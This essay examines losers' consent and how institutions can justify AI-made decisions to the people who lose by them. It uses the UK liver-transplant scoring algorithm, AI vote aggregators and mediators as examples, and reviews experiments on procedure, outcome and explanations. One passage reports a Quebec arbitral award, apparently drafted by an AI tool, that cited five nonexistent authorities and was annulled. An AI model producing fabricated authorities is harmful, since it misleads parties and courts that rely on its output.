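# Justifying AI decisions to the people who lose by them

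## Losers' consent and decisions made by AI: the basic ideas

Losers' consent is the willingness of people who did not get the option they preferred to accept the decision as binding and the process as legitimate. Political scientists developed the idea for elections. It now also applies to AI systems that rank patients for transplants, combine votes, or draft common positions for groups that disagree, because some people get less than they wanted. It is an open question what the institution behind such a system should tell those people, and whether telling them makes them more willing to accept the result.

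Sarah Meredith joined the UK waiting list for a liver transplant in July 2021. Two years later, at 31, she was in pain every day from a rare complication of cystic fibrosis and had moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital. She had not put her phone on silent since joining the list, but the call had not come. BBC News told her story in 2023 in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. About 700 people were on the list, and 69 had died the year before while waiting. Since 2018 a computer algorithm has set the order for most of these transplants. It calculates a score from 21 facts about the patient, such as age and the type and severity of the disease, and seven about the donor. Before the algorithm, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days.

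The Transplant Benefit Score uses fairly conventional statistics. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe two models that they fitted to national registry data. One predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list, and the other predicts how long the patient will survive after a transplant. The score combines the two, so a patient ranks high when the models predict a short life without the liver and a much longer one with it. The scheme is very different from a chatbot, but it does the job of an AI allocator, meaning a system that divides places, money, tasks or other scarce goods among parties with competing claims.

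Meredith thought that her age and unusual combination of conditions were working against her. The officials who spoke to BBC News did not deny that younger patients wait longer, but they gave reasons, of a sort, for accepting the loss. Olive McGowan, chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, said that it has to prevent deaths on the list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change in favour of one group would put another at a disadvantage.

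### Winners, losers and why the losers matter more

The standard work on the subject is *Losers' Consent*, a 2005 book on elections by Anderson, Blais and colleagues. It starts from the winner-loser gap, which means that people who backed the losing side tend to trust political institutions less, and to be less satisfied with democracy, than people who backed the winners. According to PRIO's project summary, *Losers' Consent*, the researchers used the 1999–2000 European Values Study to compare 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries. They treat the gap as a persistent feature of democratic politics, and they explain people's readiness to accept defeat partly by who the losers are and partly by the political setting in which they lose. Moehler (2005), in *Free and fair or fraudulent and forged*, found the same gap in survey answers from more than 20,000 people in 12 African countries,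 where losers were less inclined than winners to trust institutions, to consent to government authority and to feel that voting matters.

Surveys of this kind have a weakness that also applies to AI. Many of them ask how satisfied people are with democracy, but a dissatisfied voter may still pay taxes, obey the new law and vote next time. The gap between winners and losers is therefore good evidence that losing makes people less satisfied, but weaker evidence about what they will refuse to do.

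Why attend to the losers at all, when the winners are often more numerous? Mostly because the winners need no persuading. They have what they wanted, and complying costs them little. The losers bear the cost, and they are the ones who may appeal, obstruct, ignore the decision or leave. Esaiasson, in *Good losers in Democracy*, points out that governments make a multitude of unwelcome decisions every day, and that the long-term stability of a democracy depends on the losing citizens staying loyal to the state. (Winners can do damage too, by rewriting the rules so that they keep winning, but a single decision seldom hangs on that.)

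A liver patient has hardly any of these options. The organ goes to somebody else whether she agrees or not. Consent still matters to the scheme, but it shows in whether patients and their doctors trust the ranking enough to work with it, how hard patient groups campaign for a different formula, and perhaps whether the public keeps donating.

Esaiasson also distinguishes losing an election from losing a concrete decision made between elections, such as a higher fuel tax, a school closure or a new wind farm. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Good loser messages support democracy*, these concrete decisions affect people more directly, and a feeling that they are unfair can gradually weaken trust in the whole system. Most decisions that an institution would hand to an AI system are of this kind.

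### Voice, consistency and dignity

People who dislike a result need another reason to accept it, and the usual suggestion is that the way the decision was made can provide one. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this research in the 1970s with staged disputes in which they varied who controlled the presentation of evidence. People who could present their own case tended to judge the procedure fairer, even when the verdict went against them. Thibaut and Walker supposed that people valued this control because it gave them some influence over the outcome. In the 1980s, E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler added that the way an authority treats people shows them where they stand in the group, so a hearing can matter to them even if it doesn't change the outcome.

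Three qualities of a procedure recur in this research. Voice is the chance to state one's view before the decision. Consistency means applying the same rule to everyone and over time. Dignity means that the authority treats people with respect and recognizes that it owes them an answer.

The liver scheme does well on consistency, since one formula ranks everybody in the same category, but it has failed at least once. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records an "unexpected and untested change" that entered the scheme in September 2019 alongside updates to kidney and pancreas offering and altered the number of patients who came up as named candidates until staff removed it eight days later. The scheme does less well on voice, since no patient argues her case before the algorithm produces a score. Patients did get a collective say in March 2025,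 seven years after the launch, when British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited them to contribute to an official review. A formula cannot provide dignity, so that responsibility falls on clinicians. The surgeon Nigel Heaton told BBC News that he struggles to support younger patients when he believes they could be waiting for years.

A procedural arrangement is how an institution in fact made a decision, while perceived procedural fairness is how fair a given person judges that procedure to be. An institution can directly change only the arrangement. Researchers disagree about how much, if at all, fair procedures raise acceptance of decisions. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues express doubt in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016).

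### Some distinctions

"Legitimacy" has two senses. Normative legitimacy is whether a decision-maker has the right to decide, whatever people think of it. Perceived legitimacy is whether people believe it has that right. If a hospital let an unauthorised program rank its patients and never told them, it could have perceived legitimacy without normative legitimacy. Surveys and experiments measure only perceived legitimacy.

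A Quebec court dealt with the normative kind in April 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a care provider and its association had claimed about CAD 1,225,000 from Santé Québec, a public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice of dispute had missed a 90-day deadline. The claimants went to court and argued, among other things, that an AI tool had drafted the award. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that five of the sources cited in the award did not exist (three judgments, one earlier award and one scholarly article), and that a sixth, a genuine tribunal decision, did not back up the point it was cited for. The judge found the deadline valid but annulled the award, because the parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to his own reasoning, which he had no power to delegate. Ziegler and Cyr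 (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, write that the court expects proper reasons to discipline the analysis, raise public confidence, let the parties understand the outcome and make review possible. The claimants may well lose again before a new arbitrator, but they will have received the reasoning of a person with the right to decide.

Decision acceptance is the stated or actual willingness to abide by a decision. It is different from satisfaction, since a driver who pays a parking fine while complaining about it has still accepted the fine. People who get what they wanted may still think the procedure was bad. Shona McFadyen, aged 30, received a liver after waiting almost four years and told BBC News that the system was unfair.

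The most important distinction for what an AI system should tell people is between a descriptive explanation (how a decision came about) and a justification (why it was right or permissible). "Your score was lower because the models predict that you will survive longer without a transplant" is a descriptive explanation. "We give livers to the patients with the most to gain, because that saves the most years of life" is a justification, which a patient can reject even if they fully believe the explanation.

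Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that research on explainable AI has mostly produced descriptive explanations, such as which inputs weighed most in a result. People subject to a decision tend to want a justification instead. They see the system as carrying out the intentions of the institution that deployed it, so they ask whether those intentions are defensible. Kolářová and Schmude sketch what a fuller answer might look like for a system that the Austrian employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. One information sheet gives arguments for and against the view that a wrong classification could harm a jobseeker. Another lists the ethical principles the agency claimed to follow.

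Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, and it claims that a justification can make a hard decision easier to accept if the person shares the institution's values. In the liver case, some patients do not. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Stating those aims begins to justify the decisions, but it does not explain why the aims should come before the equal chance for every age group that Heaton wants. Whether the institution owes patients that further argument is a question for political philosophy.

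### Three roles for AI, and what losing means in each

An AI system can combine votes by collecting or predicting people's preferences and applying a rule that produces one result for everybody. The losers have to live under the same policy as the winners. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this kind, built expressly with losers' consent in mind. An AI interviewer talks to participants for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. A language model then estimates from the transcript how far each of them would support a proposal such as a $30 federal minimum wage. Users vote, see the whole group plotted by predicted support, listen to recordings of people who hold other views, and finally read the majority decision with a brief justification. They can dispute the model's prediction about themselves.

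Fulay and colleagues tried this on 181 online crowd-workers, who all saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the visualization reported more trust, more understanding of others and a stronger sense that the decisions were legitimate, but they were not consistently more willing to engage with the people they disagreed with. Because the experiment did not change any actual minimum wage, it is much better evidence about perceived legitimacy than about whether people would abide by a loss that affected their lives.

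When an AI acts as an allocator, the loss falls on individuals. One person gets the liver, the school place or the grant, and another gets less, waits, or gets nothing. The loser may not know when it happened. Meredith could not point to a day on which the scheme decided against her, because all she experienced was not getting a call.

An AI mediator collects the views of several parties and proposes a common position or settlement. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements from participants' written opinions. A party loses to the extent that the draft weakens or omits its points. The parties can usually reject the draft, so a dissatisfied party has more power than an outvoted citizen or a patient on a list. But agreeable wording can hide from people how much they have given up, and Fulay and colleagues warn that premature consensus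 can silence disagreement and weaken legitimacy.

### How an AI decision differs from an election

Most of what political scientists know about losers comes from elections, and it may not easily apply to decisions made by AI. During an election campaign, the eventual losers hear the other side's reasons and try to change people's minds, but there is no campaign before an algorithm ranks a waiting list.

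Election losers also know that they will get another chance, and roughly when, but an AI system stays in force until somebody decides to change it. The liver scheme has changed several times. Its managers updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023, after discussion in committee, they set the weight of one factor (whether the patient was in hospital) to zero. But a patient who loses under the current formula cannot count on a set date for reviewing it unless the institution deliberately schedules one.

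The rule itself is also harder to understand. Everyone knows what it means to have fewer votes, but the liver score draws on 28 inputs and two survival models. Allen and colleagues have published an account of the models, and the British Liver Trust gives patients a plain-language version. Even so, PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission from patient groups, still asked for peer review of the calculation, open publication in a form that patients and the public could understand, and a review of the weight given to age. Publishing a model evidently does little to help a patient who wants to know why she ranks where she does.

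Finally, an election is one large decision that everybody hears about, while the liver scheme made 9,915 offers to named patients in its first ninety months, excluding a pause early in the pandemic, or between three and four a day. An appeal against any single offer would achieve little, because the younger patients' complaint is about the pattern across all the offers. An individual patient cannot see that pattern from her place on the list.

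## How procedure and outcome each affect acceptance

An institution that wants people to accept a loss can seldom give them a better outcome, but it can change how it decides. The managers of the liver scheme could let patients argue their case before the algorithm ranks them, or have a panel of surgeons do the ranking. Either change would increase acceptance among the patients who wait longest only if they saw the new procedure as fairer, and if seeing it that way made them more willing to accept the result.

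Researchers have often studied each of these links, but rarely both together. In 2009 Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure itself. Of those, three looked at whether people accepted the decision, and none compared the strength of the two links.

### A model with four paths

To fill this gap, Esaiasson and colleagues built a model that adds the outcome. Whether people get the outcome they wanted can affect their acceptance directly, and it can also affect how they view the procedure. The researchers estimated both effects in their first experiment.

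| Path | From | To | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Procedural arrangement | Perceived procedural fairness | 0.285 |
| B | Perceived procedural fairness | Decision acceptance | 0.378 |
| C | Outcome favourability | Perceived procedural fairness | 0.196 |
| D | Outcome favourability | Decision acceptance | 0.323 |

The researchers recruited 312 adults at Gothenburg's central station and asked them to imagine that their municipality had to decide whether to ban religious symbols, such as veils and crucifixes, from its schools. Participants said which result they would prefer, then read that either citizens in a referendum or expert administrators had imposed or rejected the ban. The researchers assigned these versions at random. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how fair the decision process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. The estimates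 treat each scale as running from 0 to 1, so 0.1 means a tenth of the whole scale.

Holding a referendum instead of leaving the matter to experts raised perceived fairness by 0.285. A person who moved from the bottom of the fairness scale to the top would move up the acceptance scale by 0.378. Multiplying the two gives the effect that the procedure has by way of perceived fairness:

0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108

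The model also includes an effect of procedure on acceptance that doesn't go through perceived fairness. This effect is estimated at −0.011, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding it brings the total effect to 0.097, or a little over half a point on the original seven-point question.

The outcome works both directly and through perceived fairness:

0.323 + (0.196 × 0.378) = 0.397

Getting the preferred result was therefore worth about 2.4 points on the same question, four times as much as getting a referendum.

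Path B is strong in these figures, slightly stronger than the direct effect of the outcome, which makes the research easy to misread. If people surveyed after a decision are asked only how fair the procedure was and whether they accept the result, a close association between their answers doesn't show that the institution could gain much acceptance by improving its procedures. The institution controls only the arrangement, not how fair people think it is, and here even a change as large as calling a referendum moved perceived fairness by less than a third of the scale. People who lose also rate the procedure as less fair because they lost, so some of the association between fairness and acceptance comes from the outcome, which affects both. Even a hypothetical procedure that moved everyone from the bottom of the fairness scale to the top would add only 0.378 to acceptance, slightly less than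 the gap between winners and losers.

Path B, the estimated effect of perceived fairness on acceptance, may be too high. Esaiasson and colleagues randomly varied the procedure and the decision, but they could only measure perceived fairness, and they acknowledge that causation may run both ways. People who have accepted a decision may then describe the process more kindly. The total effects of 0.097 and 0.397 do not depend on the direction of causation between fairness and acceptance, because they come from comparing people who read different versions.

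### What the other experiments found

There were 27 main experiments, all in Sweden. Eighteen used written scenarios like the one about religious symbols. In the other nine, the researchers gave each high school class real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. The pupils discussed the choice, usually for about twenty minutes, and then the class reached its decision by a procedure the researchers had picked at random.

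Fifteen of the 27 compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or elected representatives. The rest kept the type of procedure fixed and varied its quality. For example, some varied whether pupils could discuss the matter first, or whether they voted in secret or in the open. Some scenarios varied whether the public debate had been calm or spiteful, or whether turnout had been high or low.

A favourable outcome raised acceptance in all 27 experiments, while the total effect of the procedure was statistically significant in only seven. The unweighted average of the published estimates is about 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome effect as "consistently about twice as strong", but that was roughly the smallest gap in any of the experiments. The 27 experiments are not fully independent, since they come from twelve rounds of data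 collection and some reuse the same participants. However, a later experiment with 1,001 randomly selected Swedish adults had similar results. It concerned the heated question of whether towns should be able to ban begging. A referendum raised acceptance by a non-significant 0.024 compared with a council decision, while getting the preferred result raised it by 0.416.

The experiments on voice are most relevant to anyone planning to add a hearing, or an AI interview, to a system that decides by itself. When experts made the decision, letting pupils discuss it beforehand raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015, an increase that could easily be due to chance. When the pupils decided by direct vote, a discussion beforehand did not make the procedure seem fairer, perhaps because they already had a say.

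Procedure had its largest effect in the classroom when the researchers sided with the option that had just lost and made the pupils vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 higher in the classes where they let the result stand. A decent authority may therefore lose a good deal by corrupting its procedures, though Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that it has little to gain by improving them further.

The classroom experiments also give a reason to think the outcome effect may be overstated. When the choice between charity and a party was imaginary, getting their way raised pupils' acceptance by 0.508, although only 57 pupils took part. With real money and the same contrast between a vote and experts, it raised acceptance by 0.176 in one comparison and 0.262 in the other. People may overestimate how badly they will take a loss, or classmates who will spend years together may be more forgiving than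 strangers. The smaller outcome effect did not come with a larger procedure effect, which averaged about 0.02 across the nine classroom experiments.

### The case for procedures

Tom Tyler, the best-known defender of the opposite view, advises authorities to act in ways that lead people to see their procedures as fair. An authority that makes many decisions will disappoint most people at some point, so it cannot base its standing on giving them what they want, but it can treat all of them fairly. The case for Tyler's advice starts from this point, which the Swedish results do not contradict. According to *Decision Makers and Decision Recipients*, Tyler and Lind found that disputants judged a procedure fair if they trusted the authority, thought the procedure neutral and felt that it respected their rights. Someone who loses a case after such treatment can still feel like a valued member of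 the community that decided it, and so has a reason to go along with the ruling. In Tyler's 1980s survey of criminal defendants, fair treatment predicted satisfaction with the courts better than the outcome did.

Tyler's defenders can also argue that Esaiasson and colleagues measured the wrong thing, or measured it too soon, because a single decision gives people little time to form a view of the authority behind it. Esaiasson and colleagues concede that fair arrangements may build long-term trust even when they don't make people more willing to accept a particular decision.

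The best evidence that procedure affects acceptance concerns the people who lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed results from 45 independent samples and concluded that procedures matter most when outcomes are bad. Winners tend to be content however the decision was made, while losers react especially badly if they also think the procedure was unfair.

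*Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994) reports three studies of layoffs, covering people who had lost their jobs, colleagues who had stayed, and employees who knew they would soon have to go. A more severe outcome made people react worse if they thought the procedure unfair, but made no difference if they thought it reasonably fair. Other studies observed behaviour, including one by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg that Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe. Greenberg paid students fairly or unfairly for clerical work, and varied how carefully the experimenter had determined the pay and how considerately the experimenter treated them. Students stole the most money when both the pay and the procedure were unfair.

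One explanation for the pattern is that losers compare what they got with what they might have got. After a fair procedure, they find it harder to imagine a better result that they ought to have had, so they feel less resentment. Another is that people use the current procedure to predict future outcomes, and can accept one loss if the procedure gives them a good chance next time. That prospect is little reassurance to a liver patient who may not survive the wait.

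The disagreement with the Swedish team is easier to see in an equation. Let F be perceived fairness, and let O be 1 for people who got what they wanted and 0 for people who did not:

acceptance = constant + bF + dO + kFO

The benefit of greater fairness is b for a loser and b + k for a winner. In Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern, k is negative, so fairness does more for losers than for winners. If that pattern holds, an average over both groups, such as the 0.097 in the first Swedish experiment, understates the effect of a better procedure on losers, who most need persuading.

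Esaiasson and colleagues looked for such an effect, found no evidence of it, and left k out of their model. Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's main table includes only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one important measure. One of these, a study of employees disciplined by their supervisors, tested 18 possible interactions and found five. A footnote names five studies that found no interaction and three that found the reverse. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an overall estimate because the measures varied so much, so an institution cannot learn from their review how much difference a fair procedure would make. Esaiasson and colleagues' main experiments had between 57 and 312 participants each. Detecting a modest difference between two effects takes far more people than detecting either effect alone, so these experiments could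 easily have missed a small negative k.

### Can both sides be right?

The findings may differ because they concern different kinds of decision. Psychologists have mostly studied decisions about one person, such as a refused building permit, while Esaiasson and colleagues studied policies that apply to everybody. Many of the people in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's table were litigants, job applicants, employees facing discipline, or academics whose manuscripts a journal had rejected. Procedure plausibly counts for more with these people because the authority has looked at each person's own case, carefully or carelessly, whereas a voter in a referendum has no such dealings with it. If so, Tyler's evidence would apply better to an AI allocator that ranks patients than to a system that combines votes on a minimum wage.

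The division has exceptions, though. The same table includes a smoking ban that covered 732 clerical employees of a financial company, where the heaviest smokers' acceptance depended on how considerately the company had treated them. A pay freeze at a factory produced a similar pattern. Outcomes can also matter a great deal in individual cases. Esaiasson and colleagues point out that many laboratory experiments on such decisions found much larger effects from the outcome than from the procedure, but the experimenters treated the outcome effects as a routine check that participants had noticed whether they won.

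Another part of the disagreement comes from what researchers mean by "procedure". Brockner and Wiesenfeld say they study perceptions of justice rather than any objective definition, and in many of their field studies employees rated how fair the process had been. Such ratings partly reflect disappointment over the outcome (path C). So even if laid-off workers who think the process was fair are calmer than those who do not, changing the process might not have calmed the others. This objection is weaker for laboratory studies like Greenberg's, in which the experimenter controlled both what participants were paid and how they were treated.

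Changing the actual procedure can affect how fair it seems to losers. *Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2020) drew on twelve experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 participants. In all twelve, people judged a process with citizen participation fairer than a decision by representatives, even when the result went against them. Werner and Marien also object to the usual comparison of losers with winners. Losers may well be less content, but an institution cannot turn all its losers into winners, so the useful comparison is with losers under its ordinary procedure. This is a good argument for caring about small procedural effects, especially if a change is easy to make. But it does not make the effects on acceptance larger, and the experiments' finding concerns perceived fairness rather than acceptance.

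Results also depend on whether researchers ask about the decision or about the people who made it. In *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, Magalhães and Abril adapted the Swedish model for an online survey of 939 people in Portugal. Participants imagined that their mayor had to choose between restoring run-down heritage sites and making municipal buildings accessible to people with disabilities. The mayor always chose accessibility, but the procedure varied between participants. In the version on voice, for instance, the mayor either called a meeting where citizens could speak or decided at once behind closed doors. The researchers then asked participants how satisfied they were with the municipal authorities and whether they felt more or less inclined to vote for the mayor.

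This time procedure had a larger effect than outcome. The standardized total effects of procedure on satisfaction ranged from 0.37 to 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for getting the preferred project. Procedure also mattered more for voting. Perceived fairness clearly softened the effect of an unwelcome outcome only in the version on transparency, where the mayor either published the documents before deciding or released them afterwards on request.

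The study recruited participants through social networks, and they do not represent Portugal's population. Both projects were good causes, so losing probably did not hurt much, and the bad procedures were very bad. Even so, the contrast with Sweden fits an older finding that Brockner and Wiesenfeld cite: people's satisfaction with a decision depends mostly on the outcome, while their opinion of the institution that made it depends more on the procedure. A hospital that changed its procedure might therefore earn some trust without making any patient more willing to accept her place on the list.

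### Losers with a moral conviction

Procedure seems to affect acceptance least among people who see the outcome as a matter of right and wrong. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) reviews research that identifies these people by asking how far their view on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. Answers vary between people, even on an issue like abortion. One liver patient may only hope for a higher place on the waiting list, while another may believe it is wrong for younger patients to wait longer.

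In 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could decide for themselves whether to allow physician-assisted suicide. Researchers had measured beforehand how legitimate and fair people thought the Court was. These views mattered less for people's acceptance of the ruling than the strength of their moral convictions about assisted suicide. Opponents with strong convictions thought the decision was unfair and not binding, even if they had previously respected the Court.

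Another study gave some participants a voice in how a group would divide a charitable donation and denied it to others. The charity's aims either matched or contradicted the participants' position on abortion. Participants thought it fairer to have a voice than not. But those with strong moral convictions about abortion judged the fairness of the choice of charity only by the charity's position, whether or not they had a voice. There is also some evidence from behaviour. After seeing a legal decision that violated their moral convictions, people were more likely to leave with the pen they had borrowed to fill in the questionnaire.

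Tyler and Jaime Napier have questioned whether moral conviction overrides procedure. Skitka and Mullen (2008), in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*, replied that it does in determining whether people accept a decision or find its outcome fair. They granted that people who thought a procedure fair beforehand sometimes still thought so afterwards, even with a moral stake in the result. In terms of the Swedish model, such people may lose and still consider the procedure fair, yet not accept the decision.

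Researchers cannot assign moral convictions at random, so people who hold them may differ from the rest in other ways too. Moral conviction is unlikely to explain the whole Swedish result. Two of the scenarios were about whether teachers should be allowed to take noisy phones from pupils, which was presumably not a matter of conscience for most of the teenagers who answered. The outcome effects in those scenarios were 0.398 and 0.466, at least as large as in the first experiment on religious symbols.

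### Satisfaction and effort in a tax experiment

Most of these results rely on what people said, but Tepe and Lutz (2017), in *The Effect of Voting Procedures on the Acceptance of Redistributive Taxation*, gave losers a chance to act. About 180 people took part in groups of five in a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. They spent three minutes counting the digits hidden in strings of letters and earned three cents for each correct answer. Each then privately named an ideal tax rate, and the group chose one rate for everyone. That share of each person's earnings was collected and divided equally.

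Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous, in both cases after members had exchanged seven proposals each. In the remaining groups, all five members entered a rate without exchanging proposals, and the computer picked one at random, a method known as a random dictator. Participants rated their satisfaction with the result from 0 to 10, then counted digits for another three minutes under the same tax. They did this five times, in newly mixed groups.

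Losers were most satisfied under unanimity. Those who had wanted a higher tax than they got were about 1.4 points less satisfied under majority rule than under unanimity, and about 1.2 points less satisfied under the random dictator. The differences were in the same direction but weaker for those who had wanted a lower tax. Tepe and Lutz treat these ratings as a measure of acceptance, although strictly they measure satisfaction.

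The voting rule itself may not have made the difference. Losers under unanimity had voted for the rate themselves, knowing that if the group failed to agree, everyone would lose half of their earnings and the chance to work in the second stage. Groups under unanimity also most often chose a compromise rate of 30%, while random dictators most often chose 0% or 100%. Some losers may therefore have been more satisfied because the rate was closer to their ideal. The analysis accounts for how much money people lost to the tax, but not for how far the chosen rate was from their ideal.

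The voting rule had no detectable effect on how hard people worked afterwards. Those who lost more money through the tax cut their effort more, whichever rule had produced it, and their satisfaction with the decision did not predict their effort. This is a fairly narrow test of resistance, because participants could not evade the tax or leave the group, and anyone who slowed down also gave up some of their own pay. Greenberg's students could retaliate more easily, since they gained money by stealing.

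## Whether reasons from human decision-makers soften a loss

A hearing or a vote has to come before the decision, but an institution can give its reasons afterwards, once the losers know that they have lost. Reasons are also cheap. An employer can explain a pay cut to a thousand people in one letter, while hearing each of them would take weeks. Even so, most research has looked at what authorities do before they decide, as de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) point out in *It's Not Over When It's Over?*

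A manager who explains a refusal has usually also listened to the request, answered promptly and been polite, and the employee may appreciate any of these. The most useful studies are therefore experiments in which everyone gets the same bad news and only the explanation differs.

### Four ways a reason could work

If a manager turns down an employee's request to go on a training course, explaining why could show her respect. He would be treating her as someone he owes an answer, and she may value that whatever reasons he gives.

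An explanation could also rule out bias. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, note that employees often know little about how their leaders reach decisions, so an explanation may be their main, and sometimes only, evidence of whether a decision was fair. If a manager gave out places in the order people applied, and tells an applicant who missed out, she has less reason to suspect that he favours his friends.

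The explanation could change her mind about the decision itself, for example if she learns that the company will run a better course in the spring. It could also shift the blame to circumstances. If head office has frozen the training budget, she still misses a course she wanted, but she has no reason to hold it against the manager.

These routes can overlap, but their effects should differ. If reasons help by showing respect, a courteous message should help even if it explains little. Ruling out bias should make losers rate the process as fairer without thinking any better of the decision, whereas new information should improve their opinion of it. Shifting the blame should make them less angry with the decision-maker, provided they believe the decision-maker had no choice.

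### Excuses and justifications at work

Researchers who study workplaces distinguish excuses from justifications. A manager who gives an excuse admits that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it. A manager who gives a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the outcome is as bad as it looks, either by appealing to a higher goal (the pay cut saves jobs) or by comparing it with something worse (other firms cut more). This sense of "justification" is narrower than the usual one.

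Bies and Shapiro (1987), in *Interactional Fairness Judgments*, gave business students written cases about a manager's questionable conduct. Half of the students also read an excuse for the conduct, and they thought the manager fairer and endorsed him more than the other students did. Bies and Shapiro then asked students to recall a time when their own boss had refused them something. Students who thought better of the boss's explanation tended to think the boss fairer and to report less anger and resentment.

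The two results deserve different weight. In the written cases, the researchers controlled who read the excuse, but the students were judging someone else's manager and had lost nothing themselves. The recalled refusals were real losses, but people who have forgiven a boss may remember the explanation as better than it was. Much of the later fieldwork has the same weakness because it relies on employees' ratings of how adequate an explanation was.

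Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, combined the results of 54 independent samples. They found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought their treatment was, as well as their cooperation, retaliation (anything from anger and complaints to theft) and withdrawal (including absenteeism and quitting). Explanations helped more after unfavourable outcomes, and excuses helped more than justifications.

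Shaw and colleagues had used fairness theory to predict the advantage of excuses over justifications. According to the theory, people blame a decision-maker when they can imagine a better outcome and think he could and should have acted differently. An excuse is meant to show that he could not have, while a justification concedes that he could have and defends what he did. One believable fact, such as a frozen budget, may be enough to settle whether he had a choice, but whether he chose rightly depends on values, and the losers may well not share his.

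The advantage has limits. The excuse has to be believable, as the trade publication PLANSPONSOR noted in its report on the research. In one study that Bobocel and Zdaniuk review, observers who read an inadequate excuse for a workplace diversity policy thought the policy less fair than those who read no explanation. In another, people who imagined that their manager had refused them something found him friendlier but a weaker leader if he passed responsibility to others. In a third, an excuse did not make wrongs done to a hypothetical Black victim seem less unjust to Black respondents. The researchers suggested that these respondents' own experience of injustice had made them quicker to sympathize with the victim.

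Evidence about customers is mixed. Companies that answered complaints by accepting responsibility, either apologizing or justifying what they had done, got better reactions than companies that made excuses, perhaps because customers who complain have probably already decided who is to blame. But *Explanations*, a study of how firms recover from service failures, found that apologies and excuses satisfied customers more than justifications did, as long as the explanation was good.

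Institutions that choose their own rules face a further problem with excuses. NHS Blood and Transplant can truthfully tell a liver patient that there are too few livers, and nobody will blame it for the shortage. But it also chose the formula that ranks the patients, so pointing to the shortage won't answer a patient who asks why younger people wait longer. It has to justify the formula, and justifications did less well than excuses in the meta-analysis.

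### Courtesy without content

Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a 2004 study by Skarlicki, Folger and Gee in which some participants received a bad outcome with a polite message or an apology that had no substance. They thought their treatment was less fair than participants who received no message, and they were more likely to suspect manipulation. This suggests that reasons don't work mainly by showing respect, since a kind message should then have helped even though it explained nothing.

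Respect does seem to make a substantive explanation more effective. In laboratory and field experiments, Jerald Greenberg varied how thoroughly an explanation covered the decision and how much concern the person giving it showed for the recipient. Each helped, and explanations worked best with both. Other researchers found that the features of a good explanation influenced people more when they heard it from someone than when they read it, possibly because tone of voice helps listeners judge sincerity.

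Details about the individual case also make explanations more influential, at least for job applicants. One study found that personal information strengthened both the good and the bad effects of explanations. A rejected applicant who learns exactly where she fell short may accept the decision more readily but also think less of herself.

The effect of an explanation also depends on who gives it. When a hospital reorganized its nurses' work, nurses were more likely to believe management's explanation if they already trusted management or if their colleagues believed it. So an explanation may help least when an institution most needs it, because people the institution has disappointed before are less likely to believe it.

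### Officials and politicians

*Will citizens take no for an answer?* (Esaiasson, 2010) reports two scenario experiments in which an individual official always decided against the citizen, while the official's conduct varied according to a set standard. Better conduct made people more willing to accept the decision, but by much less than one would expect from the association between acceptance and feeling fairly treated. People who believed they had a moral right to a favourable decision were less likely to accept a refusal however the official behaved. Because good conduct includes more than giving reasons, its effect is a rough upper limit on how much explaining a refusal well could increase acceptance, at least in situations like these.

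In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson found that people accepted a policy more readily when elected politicians listened to citizens or explained themselves than when politicians simply followed majority opinion. The benefit depended on citizens believing that the politicians had really paid attention to them, and people who disliked the policy were hard to convince of this.

In *Explaining Explanations* (2015), Christian Grose, Neil Malhotra and Robert Van Houweling studied how US senators explained their positions to constituents on opposite sides of an issue. They found that most senators adapted the explanation to the reader. When they tested these explanations on members of the public, the adapted ones won support for the senator, especially from people who disagreed with the senator's vote. But a voter can think better of a politician after reading such an explanation and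 remain just as opposed to the law.

Publishing the reasons for a decision may make it less necessary to let people watch it being made. *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), by Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues, used scenarios about decisions in schools to compare transparency in process, where people can watch the decision being made, with transparency in rationale, where decision-makers meet in private and publish their reasons afterwards. Careful reasons published after a private meeting could make people more willing to accept the procedure. Opening the meeting did better only when the participants came close to the ideal of democratic discussion, possibly because an open meeting can also expose bargaining or bad temper.

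### Messages from the losing side
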